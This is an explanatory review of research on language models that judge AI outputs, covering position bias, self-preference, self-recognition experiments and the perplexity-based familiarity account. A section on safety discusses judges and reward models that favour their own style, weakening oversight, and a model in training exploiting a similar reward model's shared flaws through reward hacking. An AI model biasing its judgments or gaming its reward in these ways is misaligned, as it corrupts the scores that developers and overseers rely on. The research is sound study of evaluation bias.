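# Self-preference and self-recognition in language models that judge AI outputs

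## How language models judge outputs, and what self-preference means

Self-preference is the tendency of a language model to favour its own outputs when it judges them against texts by other models or people. It matters because language models now do much of the judging in AI research. They grade chatbot answers, rank systems on public benchmarks and supply scores for training newer models. Researchers use them because human graders are slower and cost more, and no simple program can check the answer to an open-ended question. The judge is the model that evaluates a text, and the generator is the model that produced it. The same model can be both, in which case its verdict may not be neutral.

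The main argument for using such judges is that they agree with people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and compared verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4 with those of 58 human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. A judge with high average agreement can still consistently favor one particular author's outputs.

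### From a prompt to a score

In a pairwise comparison the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one. A minimal prompt for news summaries might read:

> Here is a news article, followed by two summaries of it. Which summary is better? Reply with 1 or 2 only.

In pointwise scoring the judge sees a single output and gives it a score:

> Here is a news article, followed by one summary of it. Rate the summary from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Reply with the number only.

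The MT-Bench prompts are longer. They contain instructions for the judge to give a short explanation before the verdict and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. They also allow a tie, and some include a reference answer. In mathematics, adding a reference answer reduced the number of trials in which GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer from 14 of 20 under the default prompt to 3 of 20.

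Pairwise comparison takes a lot of compute on a large leaderboard because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Pointwise scoring scales better, but it can miss small differences between outputs, and its absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

The simplest way to score a model is to use only the judge's final verdicts. The model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and its pointwise result is the average of its ratings. A finer method uses the probabilities behind each verdict. Before the judge outputs "1" or "2", it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it assigns 0.60 to "1", 0.20 to "2" and the rest to other tokens, its confidence in the first summary is 0.60 divided by 0.80, or 0.75. For ratings, the probabilities give a weighted average. If the judge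 assigns 0.2 to a score of 3, 0.5 to 4 and 0.3 to 5, the average is 4.1.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, calculates self-preference from both pairwise choices and pointwise ratings. For the ratings, it divides the judge's rating of its own text by the sum of its ratings for the two texts, so 0.5 means no preference. Ratings of 4.1 and 3.9 give 0.51, and even ratings of 5 and 1 give only 0.83. Pointwise preferences therefore cluster near 0.5 and are not directly comparable with pairwise ones.

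### Position bias and the swapped order

A judge comparing two outputs may pick one because of its place in the prompt, a tendency called position bias. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that the two answers differed little, and showed them to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2%, and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Claude-v1 picked whichever answer came first in 75.0% of cases.

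Position bias shrinks as the gap in quality widens. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, its verdicts stayed the same after the order of the answers was swapped in 98.8% of cases, against 67.5% when the rival was Claude-v1. Position matters mostly in close calls, where a preference for the judge's own text could also have the most effect.

The standard correction for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the outputs. A constant preference for the first position then helps each output once. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* treats position bias as relatively easy to address for this reason, but papers combine the two answers differently. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same output wins in both orders, and otherwise call a tie. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) keeps a clear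 verdict if the other run gives a tie, and records a tie if the two runs contradict each other. Panickssery and colleagues average the confidences. If a judge gives its own summary 0.90 in first place and 0.40 in second, the average is 0.65, a moderate self-preference, while either of the other two rules would give a tie.

The choice of rule matters because reversals are common. In Panickssery and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases when the order of the summaries was swapped, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. Swapping keeps position bias from being mistaken for self-preference, as it would be if the judge's own answer always came first. It does not remove self-preference, because a text has the same author in either position.

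### Where judge and generator coincide

The overlap between the judge and the models it judges is most visible in benchmarks. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 is both the judge and one of the models being scored, and its answers received the highest average, 8.99 out of 10. The overlap also occurs in training. A reward model scores outputs so that another model can learn to produce higher-scoring ones, and developers may build the reward model from a close relative of the model in training. In training on AI feedback, such as Anthropic's constitutional AI, a language model supplies judgments that would otherwise come from people. In self-refinement, a model criticises its own draft and rewrites it. Panickssery and colleagues warn that self-preference in these settings would weaken oversight, and that a model that learns from its own feedback could amplify the bias.

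The problem can arise even when the judge and the generator are different models. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes how system rankings become distorted when the judge belongs to the same family as a system under test. Training a model on a judge's outputs can create a similar link between the two. Zheng and colleagues trained the open model LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 conversations, each with at least three turns written by GPT-4. Its MT-Bench score, with GPT-4 as judge, rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. They conclude that a small dataset can quickly teach a style that GPT-4 prefers, and they add that people roughly share this preference. Much of the gain may well be real, but we cannot tell how much from GPT-4's scores alone.

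### The first reports

The MT-Bench study also contains one of the earliest measurements of the effect, which it calls "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data, and that the differences were too small, to establish a bias. They also noted that it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, a problem that later work has focused on. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which presents a tool for analysing evaluations, reanalysed the same judgments and found that GPT-4 matched the experts closely except on its own answers, a bias it calls slight.

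Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) reported much higher figures for self-preference in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. They had 16 models compare answers to 50 questions, with aliases in place of model names. GPT-4 preferred its own answer in 78% of comparisons, ChatGPT in 58%, and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, in 28%. Random choice would give 24% rather than half, apparently because a preference counts only if it holds when the order of the two answers is swapped. When the prompt used real model names, GPT-4's figure fell to 6%, but this doesn't show that it judged fairly, because position alone decided 79% of its verdicts in that condition.

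Koo and colleagues define "egocentric bias" as favouring one's own responses regardless of quality, but the percentage they report does not account for quality. They acknowledge that ChatGPT's answers may simply have been better. As a check, they used BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer, and found nearly the same quality for all models, between 0.81 and 0.86. But BERTScore barely separates GPT-4 from models with 7 billion parameters, so it is probably too coarse to rule out a difference in quality.

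Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, studied a different kind of judge, one that never receives a question about quality. Metrics such as BARTScore and GPTScore rate a summary by how probable the underlying model finds it:

score(h) = Σₜ wₜ log p(hₜ | h₁, …, hₜ₋₁, S)

Here hₜ is the token at position t of the summary, S is the source article or a human-written reference summary, and the weights wₜ are normally equal. Liu and colleagues ran 20 such metrics on summaries of 500 articles from each of two news datasets. The metrics tended to give higher scores to summaries from their own underlying model, most clearly when scoring used only the source article. The tendency was stronger when the scoring and generating models also matched in size and fine-tuning. Some metrics also favoured longer summaries. The available human ratings covered too few summaries and generators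 to support a firm conclusion about quality.

Some self-preference is nearly built into this kind of metric, because a model generates text by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability. A judge that answers a prompt may not behave the same way, so this has to be tested separately. Self-preference has persisted since the models of 2023. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that judges that handle both images and text still tend to favour their own outputs and still vary widely in their sensitivity to order.

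### Two definitions and a worked example

Most later work builds on definitions from Panickssery and colleagues. Self-preference means that a model favours its own outputs over texts by people or other models. Self-recognition means that a model can distinguish its own outputs from such texts. Both terms describe measurable behaviour and don't imply that the model has any notion of itself. Either can occur without the other. A model that writes short sentences and rewards short sentences will favour its own work even if it can't recognise that work as its own. Another model might recognise its own text by a phrase it often uses, but score the text no higher as a result.

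Self-preference under this definition is not by itself a bias, although researchers often use the term for the narrower case in which the judge's own text is no better than the alternative. Distinguishing the two requires a gold label, which is an independent assessment of quality. Gold labels can come from tests, such as running a program or checking a numerical answer, from human annotators, or from third-party models. Tests are the most reliable source but work only for tasks with checkable answers. Human labels cover more tasks but are noisier. The MT-Bench experts, for example, agreed with each other 81% of the time.

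An invented example shows why a gold label is needed. A judge compares its own answers with one rival's on 100 questions, with the order swapped and no ties, and picks its own answer 70 times. At least three different kinds of judge could produce this result.

| Judge | Own answer really better | Picks own when better | Own answer really worse | Picks own when worse | Total own picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
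| Better generator | 70 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Biased judge | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Guessing judge | 40 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The better generator writes the better answer 70 times and picks its own answer in only those cases, so it makes no mistakes. The biased judge writes answers no better than its rival's and can distinguish good answers from bad, but it still picks its own answer in 20 of the 50 cases where that answer is worse. The guessing judge answers 40 of the questions well and correctly picks its own answers. The other 60 are too hard for it, so it answers them badly, cannot detect the errors, and picks between the two answers at random.

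Gold labels show that the better generator isn't biased, but they can't distinguish the guessing judge from the biased one. Used alone, they would make the guessing judge look more biased, because it picks its own worse answer in half of the possible cases and the biased judge does so in only 40%. The two can be distinguished by replacing the judge's own bad answers with equally bad ones from another model. The guessing judge will still pick about half of them, while the biased judge will reject them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) base their test in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* on a comparison of this kind, between a judge's votes for itself and its votes for another model.

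### Three explanations

Panickssery and colleagues propose that models favour their own text because they recognise it. A second explanation is that judges reward familiar text, meaning text that is unsurprising to them (low in perplexity), as their own text usually is. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* describes this familiarity in terms of probability per token. A third explanation is that most of the effect is real quality or measurement error. Chen and colleagues stress that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are correct, while Roytburg and colleagues stress that judges give unreliable verdicts on questions they fail themselves.

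These accounts make different predictions. If quality and error explain nearly all apparent self-preference, little bias should remain once studies control for them with gold labels and substitute answers. If recognition is the cause, models must be able to identify their own text under ordinary judging conditions, and hiding or falsifying authorship should change the scores. If familiarity is the cause, models don't need to recognize their own text. The advantage should extend to related models, and perhaps to AI-written text in general over human writing, and it should shrink when a text becomes less predictable to the judge, whoever wrote it. The remedies that work also provide evidence about the cause, because rewording an answer, changing the judge and giving the judge more room to reason each act on a different supposed cause.

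## First view: judges favour their own text because they recognise it

According to the recognition account, a judge favours its own text because it recognises the text as its own. Panickssery and colleagues made the fullest case for this view in a paper for NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. They studied GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, so their results come from judges that are now several generations old.

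Earlier studies had counted how often judges picked their own answers, but had not tried to change that rate. Panickssery and colleagues measured self-recognition and self-preference separately on the same texts. They then trained judges to recognise their own writing and checked whether self-preference rose too.

### The summaries and the two questions

The texts are short news summaries. Panickssery and colleagues sampled 1,000 articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include a human-written summary of every article. An XSUM summary is a single sentence, and a CNN/DailyMail summary is a few lines of highlights. The models had to write in the same form, with at most 30 words for XSUM and three or four lines of under 20 words each for CNN/DailyMail. To remove obvious clues to authorship, the researchers deleted introductory phrases and bullet points from the models'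 summaries and matched their punctuation and capitalisation to those of the human summaries.

In the pairwise test, the judge compares one of its own summaries with one by another model or a person, without author labels. It picks the summary it prefers in response to the preference prompt, and the one it identifies as its own in response to the recognition prompt. Both prompts require an answer of only "1" or "2" and share most of their wording. The score is the judge's confidence in its own summary, averaged over both orders, so a judge that guesses or always picks the same position gets 0.5.

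In the individual test, the judge gives a single summary a pointwise rating or says whether it wrote it.

### Recognition and preference before training

GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its own summaries from those written by the other two models and by people. The average pairwise scores show how recognition and preference compare across the three judges.

| Score | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
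|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, XSUM | 0.672 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Preference, XSUM | 0.705 | 0.582 | 0.511 |
| Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | 0.747 | 0.481 | 0.505 |
| Preference, CNN/DailyMail | 0.912 | 0.431 | 0.505 |

GPT-4 recognised its own text best and also favoured it most. The other two judges hardly recognised their own text and showed little or no preference for it. Llama 2's scores on CNN/DailyMail reflect only position bias, because it chose the same position in almost every comparison, whichever summary was there. All three judges found human summaries the easiest to tell from their own and also showed the strongest self-preference against them, as the recognition account predicts.

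Recognition was much weaker when the judge saw only one summary. Only GPT-4 showed any real ability to tell authors apart in this test, but its average confidence that it had written a summary stayed below 0.20 for every source, including itself. GPT-3.5's average confidence was between 0.77 and 0.89 for every source.

GPT-4 might prefer its own summaries because they are better, so Panickssery and colleagues also had people compare the models' summaries. Twenty annotators in the United States with bachelor's degrees in the humanities judged 300 pairs, with three judgments per pair. They preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 in 57% of comparisons, GPT-4 to Llama 2 in 63%, and GPT-3.5 to Llama 2 in 58%. These margins are much smaller than GPT-4's preference for its own summaries, and the researchers conclude that its self-preference is out of proportion to the difference in quality.

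The comparison is loose because the annotators compared only model-written summaries, while the judges also judged human-written ones, where their self-preference was strongest. Disagreement among annotators also pulls win rates towards 50%. If GPT-4's summary were better in 80% of pairs, but each annotator identified the better summary only 62% of the time, GPT-4 would win only about 57% of the votes. Roytburg and colleagues later repeated the summarisation experiments with GPT-5 supplying the gold labels.

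A second argument that self-preference is disproportionate doesn't depend on annotators. If two judges agreed about the quality of their summaries in every pair, their self-preference scores against each other would add up to 1. Panickssery and colleagues found sums above 1, so in some pairs each judge favours its own summary. They can't both be right unless the summaries are about equally good. But two judges with different tastes would produce the same result, even if neither could recognise its own writing.

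### Training a judge to recognise its own summaries

Three models are too few to establish a link between recognition and preference. GPT-4 was the most capable of the three, so any ability that improves with general capability would correlate with self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues therefore changed recognition directly through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples.

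Each training example contained an article, the judge's own summary and a summary from another source. The judge learned to output the number of the summary it had written. The training examples came from half of the articles, and the tests used the other half. The training did not involve judging quality, so a rise in self-preference would suggest that it depends in some way on recognition.

GPT-3.5's self-preference rose almost exactly in step with its self-recognition. Training on 500 XSUM examples raised its XSUM recognition score from 0.535 to 0.896 and its self-preference score from 0.582 to 0.898. The share of XSUM pairs in which it preferred its own summary, whichever summary came first, rose from 30% to 85%. The effect also carried over to CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries have a different form, so GPT-3.5 had learned more than the quirks of one dataset.

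| Training given to GPT-3.5 | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Preference, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Recognition, 10 XSUM examples | 0.674 | 0.657 | 0.489 | 0.421 |
| Recognition, 500 XSUM examples | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Recognition, 500 CNN/DailyMail examples | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Picking the longer summary, XSUM | 0.572 | 0.567 | 0.474 | 0.427 |
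| Picking the longer summary, CNN/DailyMail | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Picking the summary with more vowels, CNN/DailyMail | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| Picking the more readable summary, CNN/DailyMail | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.617 | 0.629 |

Panickssery and colleagues then tested for reverse causation. Training might have made the model a better writer, so that it was right to prefer its own summaries and could recognise them by their quality. To check this, they had judges compare summaries by the fine-tuned models with summaries by the original ones. The average preference for the new summaries was 0.46, slightly below an even split, and it exceeded 0.51 in only 22% of the combinations of judge and dataset. These figures exclude training runs that had damaged the model's writing, in some cases so badly that its summaries contained only the characters "1" and "2". Better writing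 therefore doesn't explain the rise in self-preference.

The control tasks, which include the last four rows of the table, address the possibility that any fine-tuning on pairs of summaries makes a judge favour itself. Panickssery and colleagues trained models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the one with the better score on a standard readability formula. They trained others to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. None of these tasks involved authorship. When they plotted recognition against preference for all the models, the control models fell on the same straight line as those trained on recognition. The researchers take this as evidence that the link between recognition and preference is not a by-product of recognition training.

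### Swapped labels

Another experiment, which needed no training, added a source name in brackets to each summary in the preference prompt, with the two names either correct or swapped. With correct labels on XSUM, GPT-4's self-preference score was 0.73, close to its unlabelled score. With swapped labels it fell to 0.32, so GPT-4 tended to choose the other source's summary when that summary carried GPT-4's name. GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.61 to 0.46. The summaries were the same in both conditions, so the labels must have caused the change. This is the study's most direct evidence that telling a judge who wrote a text can change its verdict.

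On CNN/DailyMail, swapping the labels lowered GPT-4's score only from 0.94 to 0.89, so it still chose its own summary almost every time when the prompt credited that summary to someone else. GPT-4 may have recognised its own writing despite the false label, and its recognition score was higher on this dataset. It may equally have preferred the text for some other reason. Swapping the labels did not change Llama 2's preferences on either dataset, although adding labels of either kind raised its self-preference on XSUM from 0.51 to more than 0.80.

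The labels also carried more information than "yours" and "not yours". Any judge may favour text labelled with a strong model's name because of that model's reputation, and a label tells a judge that the text is its own only if the judge treats the name as its own. Later label experiments, such as *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), also find that changing the stated author changes the scores when the text stays the same.

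### Whether recognition drives the preference

The control tasks are the weakest part of the argument. GPT-3.5 models trained on length or vowels fall on the line because their recognition and preference scores moved together, sometimes substantially, although the training had nothing to do with authorship. After GPT-3.5 learned to pick the longer CNN/DailyMail summary, its recognition score on that dataset dropped to 0.169 and its self-preference score to 0.188. Both scores probably fell because its own summaries were usually shorter and it kept picking the longer one regardless of the prompt.

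The same thing could have happened with recognition training. The prompts for all these tasks look alike and require the same one-character answer, so a model trained on hundreds of examples of one question may answer another as if it were the same question. GPT-3.5's scores fit this reading, because the two were close after training. They were 0.896 and 0.898 on XSUM after training on XSUM, and 0.959 and 0.970 on CNN/DailyMail after training on CNN/DailyMail. For untuned GPT-4 on CNN/DailyMail, the two scores were much further apart, at 0.747 and 0.912. The line therefore shows that the answers to the two questions are correlated, but not whether one causes the other or both have another cause. The models trained to answer "1" every time don't help settle this, because averaging over both orders should give such a model 0.5 on each question.

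The April 2024 version of the paper replies to part of this objection by arguing that recognition has to rely on some feature of the text. If a model knows its own writing by its wordiness, then a link between wordiness and self-preference is part of how recognition works rather than a competing explanation. That is fair, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because almost any feature that produces self-preference could count as a cue for recognition. A judge that rewards wording it finds familiar would show the same pattern without identifying an author. The same version says that the experiments provide evidence for the causal hypothesis "without fully validating it".

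The training results also depend almost entirely on GPT-3.5. The paper reports that both fine-tuned models exceeded 90% accuracy at self-recognition, but none of its detailed results for Llama 2 trained on recognition reaches that level. After training on 500 XSUM examples, Llama 2's recognition score on XSUM, measured by average confidence, fell from 0.514 to 0.454. But a separate count of the same model's verdicts shows that it identified its own XSUM summary in both presentation orders in 65% of pairs, up from 9%.

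The Llama 2 figures may contain an error. One version of Llama 2, trained to answer "1" every time, reportedly scored 0.949 for recognition on CNN/DailyMail. The paper also reports that this model's answer depended on the order of the summaries in 98% of pairs. The two figures cannot both be right, since a pair in which the judge picks a different summary when the order is reversed can contribute at most 0.75 to the average. The paper gives no error bars or significance tests for its main results, and its authors explain that they were unsure whether the usual tests apply to these scores.

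The recognition question may also be measuring preference. A model that can't tell which of two summaries it wrote still has to answer "1" or "2", and it may simply choose the one it thinks is better, which would look like recognition. The test for reverse causation doesn't rule this out, because it checks whether the model's writing improved, not how the model chooses its answer. Some of the results from untuned models fit this explanation well. Llama 2 could not tell its own summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 struggled against GPT-4, as one would expect if each model chose the better text. But GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from Llama 2's no more easily than from GPT-3.5's, which surprised the researchers and doesn't fit any simple version of either account.

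*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) finds the same tendency in newer models, which often claim the text they consider better as their own. It also reports the best evidence since 2024 for the recognition account. After two judges were trained to claim another model's text as their own, both ranked that model's outputs higher. The ranking task had a different format from the training, so a habit of answering "1 or 2" questions in a fixed way is a less likely explanation. The result shows that training a judge to claim a text can make the judge favour it, but not that untrained judges favour their own text because they claim it.

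### A link between abilities, not single verdicts

Panickssery and colleagues argue that judges that are better at recognising their own text in general will also have a stronger general preference for it. They do not claim to have shown that a judge prefers a particular summary because it has recognised that summary.

They did measure how the two answers relate within individual pairs, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For untrained GPT-3.5, τ was 0.41 on XSUM and 0.37 on CNN/DailyMail, so it tended to prefer its own summary more strongly in the pairs where it was more confident of its authorship. After training on 500 XSUM examples, these figures rose to 0.74 and 0.82, while Llama 2 showed no similar rise. The GPT-3.5 result conflicts with the paper's statement that the correlation does not change meaningfully as recognition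 improves.

GPT-4's verdicts on CNN/DailyMail give a reason to doubt that recognition explains every choice. GPT-4 preferred its own summary in both orders in 88% of pairs, but identified it as its own in both orders in only 60%. So in at least 28% of pairs, it consistently preferred a summary that it did not consistently identify as its own. A defender of the recognition account could reply that direct questions reveal only part of what a model can detect, and that a weaker signal might still influence its preference, which these data can neither confirm nor rule out.

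To test the claim for single examples, Panickssery and colleagues proposed rewording a model's text until the model no longer recognises it, then checking whether the preference disappears. Mahbub and Feng (2025) later ran tests of this kind in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. They also found a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and preference when the judge's own answer was wrong. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports stronger self-preference for outputs that judges identify as their own. Both correlations would also appear if judges identified text as their own because they liked it, so they support a link between recognition and preference but don't show which causes the other.

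The pattern may also be specific to short news summaries. Panickssery and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with ten-sentence fables in which GPT-4 identified its own text less than half the time and did worse than GPT-3.5. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), which tested a larger and more varied group of models on other tasks, found no general self-preference. It suggests that the short, structured summaries, the small number of models or a difference in model versions could explain why the results differ.

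### Why recognition would matter for safety

Panickssery and colleagues treat self-recognition as a general ability that could affect many situations where models interact. Their evidence is that training GPT-3.5 on one set of summaries improved its self-recognition on the other, and that a few hundred examples were enough. They discuss safety risks in evaluation, training and attacks by one model on another.

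The most immediate risk is inflated benchmark scores. If a system scores higher only because it resembles the judge, its developer could mistake the higher score for progress.

In training, the same bias would weaken oversight. A reward model that gives higher scores to models like itself is least strict with the outputs that may be most familiar to it. If it favours its own style, training moves the model being trained closer to that style, and the next round of scores may favour that model even more. The researchers suggest that hiding authorship should become a standard part of judging if self-preference proves as widespread as position bias. This would help only if recognition is at least part of the cause. A judge that favours its own text without recognising it distorts ratings and weakens oversight just as much.

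Their last concern is that a model in training and its reward model may share the same flaws. A reward model only approximates what people want, so a model in training may find outputs that score well without doing what people intended, a problem known as reward hacking. Normally the model in training has to discover the reward model's errors through the scores it receives. But if the two models are very similar, they may get the goal wrong in the same way. The model in training could then ignore the feedback, pursue the mistaken goal directly and still score well. Panickssery and colleagues argue that such reward hacking would have no upper limit, even if the two models exchanged only text. Shared flaws are dangerous even without recognition, but recognition could make them easier to exploit, because a model that identifies its judge as similar has reason to expect the same errors. The summarisation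 experiments do not test this.

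## Second view: judges favour text that is familiar to them

According to the familiarity account, judges favour their own text because they can easily predict it, whether or not they recognise it. This would explain why GPT-4 consistently preferred many of its own news summaries without consistently identifying them as its own.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, using the probability that the model assigns to each token before seeing it. For a text x of N tokens that follows a prompt c, the formula is:

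perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

The sum covers the tokens that appear in the text, and dividing by N gives the average per token. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, when the model predicts the text with certainty.

Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives each word of "Sales rose sharply" a probability of 0.5. The average log-probability is −0.69 and the perplexity is 2. If the model gives the words of "Sales climbed steeply" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the average log-probability is −1.39 and the perplexity is 4. The model is then about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. The two sentences mean nearly the same thing, but a judge that rewards low perplexity would favour "Sales rose sharply". Some studies describe low perplexity as high likelihood.

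Perplexity has to be calculated with the prompt included. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, first measured the perplexity of short stories without the prompt and found that very short texts had high perplexity merely because they were short. The opening tokens of any text are hard to predict without context, and a short text has few later tokens to bring the average down. One story that consisted only of the word "Silence" had a perplexity of almost 500.

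A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for it because the model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability. Suppose that one model writes "big" 80% of the time and "large" 20% of the time, while a second model would give these words probabilities of 40% and 60%. On words written by the first model, the average perplexity is 1.6 for that model and 2.3 for the second. In general, text sampled from a model's own probabilities is, on average, at least as predictable for that model as for any other.

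A model's own text is usually more predictable to it than text from other sources, but not always, because another author may write very predictable prose. A judge that favours predictable text will therefore usually seem to favour its own. Researchers can distinguish the two preferences by giving the judge predictable text that it did not write.

### Early evidence that judges reward predictable text

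Two papers from the first half of 2024 found that judges reward predictable text more than people do. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, studied sentences written from structured data and corrections of grammatical errors. They subtracted the human score for each text from the judge's score and correlated the difference with the text's log-probability. A positive correlation means the judge overrates likely texts compared with people. The correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on sentences written from data, and 0.43 and 0.21 on grammatical corrections.

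The bias was weaker when the judge rated fluency than when it rated relevance or coverage of the data. This makes sense because predictable wording is some evidence of fluency but little evidence that a sentence includes the right facts. Ohi and colleagues could not obtain GPT-3.5's probabilities, so they used Llama 2's for it as well. They suggested that the bias might explain self-preference but left the question for later work.

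Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, called this tendency "familiarity bias". They compared GPT-4's and human experts' ratings of 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles, and measured the summaries' perplexity with a GPT-3 model. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 2 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.15, and those it rated 5 had an average of 5.34. For the experts' ratings, the averages were 6.80 and 6.36.

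Part of this pattern may come from the articles rather than the wording of the summaries. GPT-4 also gave lower coherence ratings when the source article was harder to predict, but the experts did not. An article on an unusual subject could make every summary of it harder to predict and harder for GPT-4 to assess.

### From familiar text to self-preference

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025; first released in 2024) made the fullest early case that familiarity explains self-preference. The researchers used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one or a tie. Eight of the site's models also served as judges: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Each judge saw the answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged its confidence across the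 two.

To measure bias, they adapted equal opportunity, a fairness criterion for classifiers. Their score is the difference between two rates of agreement with people:

bias = P(judge agrees | people prefer the judge's answer) − P(judge agrees | people prefer the other answer)

A judge scores 0 if it agrees with people equally often when they prefer its answer and when they prefer the other one. GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer (0.945), but in only 118 of the 278 pairs where they preferred the other answer (0.425). Its bias score was therefore 0.520, the highest of the eight judges. Two open models, Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, also showed clear bias. The other five scored close to zero, three of them slightly below.

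GPT-4's score is hard to interpret because people preferred its answer in 88% of these pairs. Suppose a judge always picks the better answer and wrote that answer itself in 900 of 1,000 pairs, while people identify the better answer 90% of the time. People will prefer the judge's answer in 820 pairs, 10 of them mistakenly, and the other answer in 180 pairs, 90 of them mistakenly. The judge therefore agrees with people 99% of the time when they prefer its answer and 50% of the time when they don't, which gives it a bias score of 0.49 even though it has no bias. If a judge usually writes the worse answer, the same rate of human error pushes its score below zero. GPT-4 may well have been biased, but human error could account for much of its score.

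Wataoka and colleagues tested familiarity separately. For each pair of answers, they calculated the difference in perplexity for the judge, and grouped pairs with similar differences. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the answer with lower perplexity. Five of the six open judges tended to favour that answer, and in four of them (two sizes of Vicuna, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia-12B) the tendency was stronger than in people. The comparison with people matters because predictable answers may also be better.

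The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. If judges favoured text because they had written it, they should choose it more often than another model's text with the same advantage in perplexity. Four of the six judges chose both at about the same rate. All six also assigned lower perplexity, on average, to their own answers than to other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that perplexity, rather than authorship, may be the fundamental cause of self-preference.

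This directly challenges the recognition account, but it has a large gap. The test leaves out GPT-4, the judge with by far the highest bias score, because the researchers could not obtain its perplexities. They added models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 series, which also reacted to perplexity more strongly than people did. But the Chatbot Arena data contain no human votes on answers by these models, so the researchers could not test whether familiarity leads the Llama models to overrate their own text.

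One of the smaller judges also fits the theory poorly. Oasst-pythia-12B favoured low-perplexity text more than people did and assigned lower perplexity to its own answers than to others, yet it showed no visible self-preference, and its bias score was slightly negative. This doesn't refute the theory, because errors in the human votes could have lowered the score if the model's answers were usually worse.

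Wataoka and colleagues suggest that judges might reward low perplexity because high perplexity may indicate a subject the model doesn't understand well, since training lowers a model's perplexity on large amounts of text. This explanation doesn't fit GPT-4, which has broad knowledge. In the cases they examined, GPT-4 often disagreed with people about style rather than facts. For example, when a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 began by explaining that it could not see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer, and each model preferred its own.

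### Preference for related models

If familiarity matters more than authorship, a judge should also favour other models that write like it. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge scored its own output, so any effect comes from family preference, meaning extra support for other models in the judge's family.

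The experiment used 194 prompts from three chatbot benchmarks. One judge from each of the four families compared every pair of candidate families in both orders, for a total of 194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgments. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The result for each pair is the average over both orders, so each candidate gets 0.5 if the judge picks a different winner when the order changes.

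A judge's support for a candidate family is the family's average result under that judge. Each judge's support for the four families adds up to 2, because every comparison divides one point between two candidates. A judge with no overall preference would give each family 0.5.

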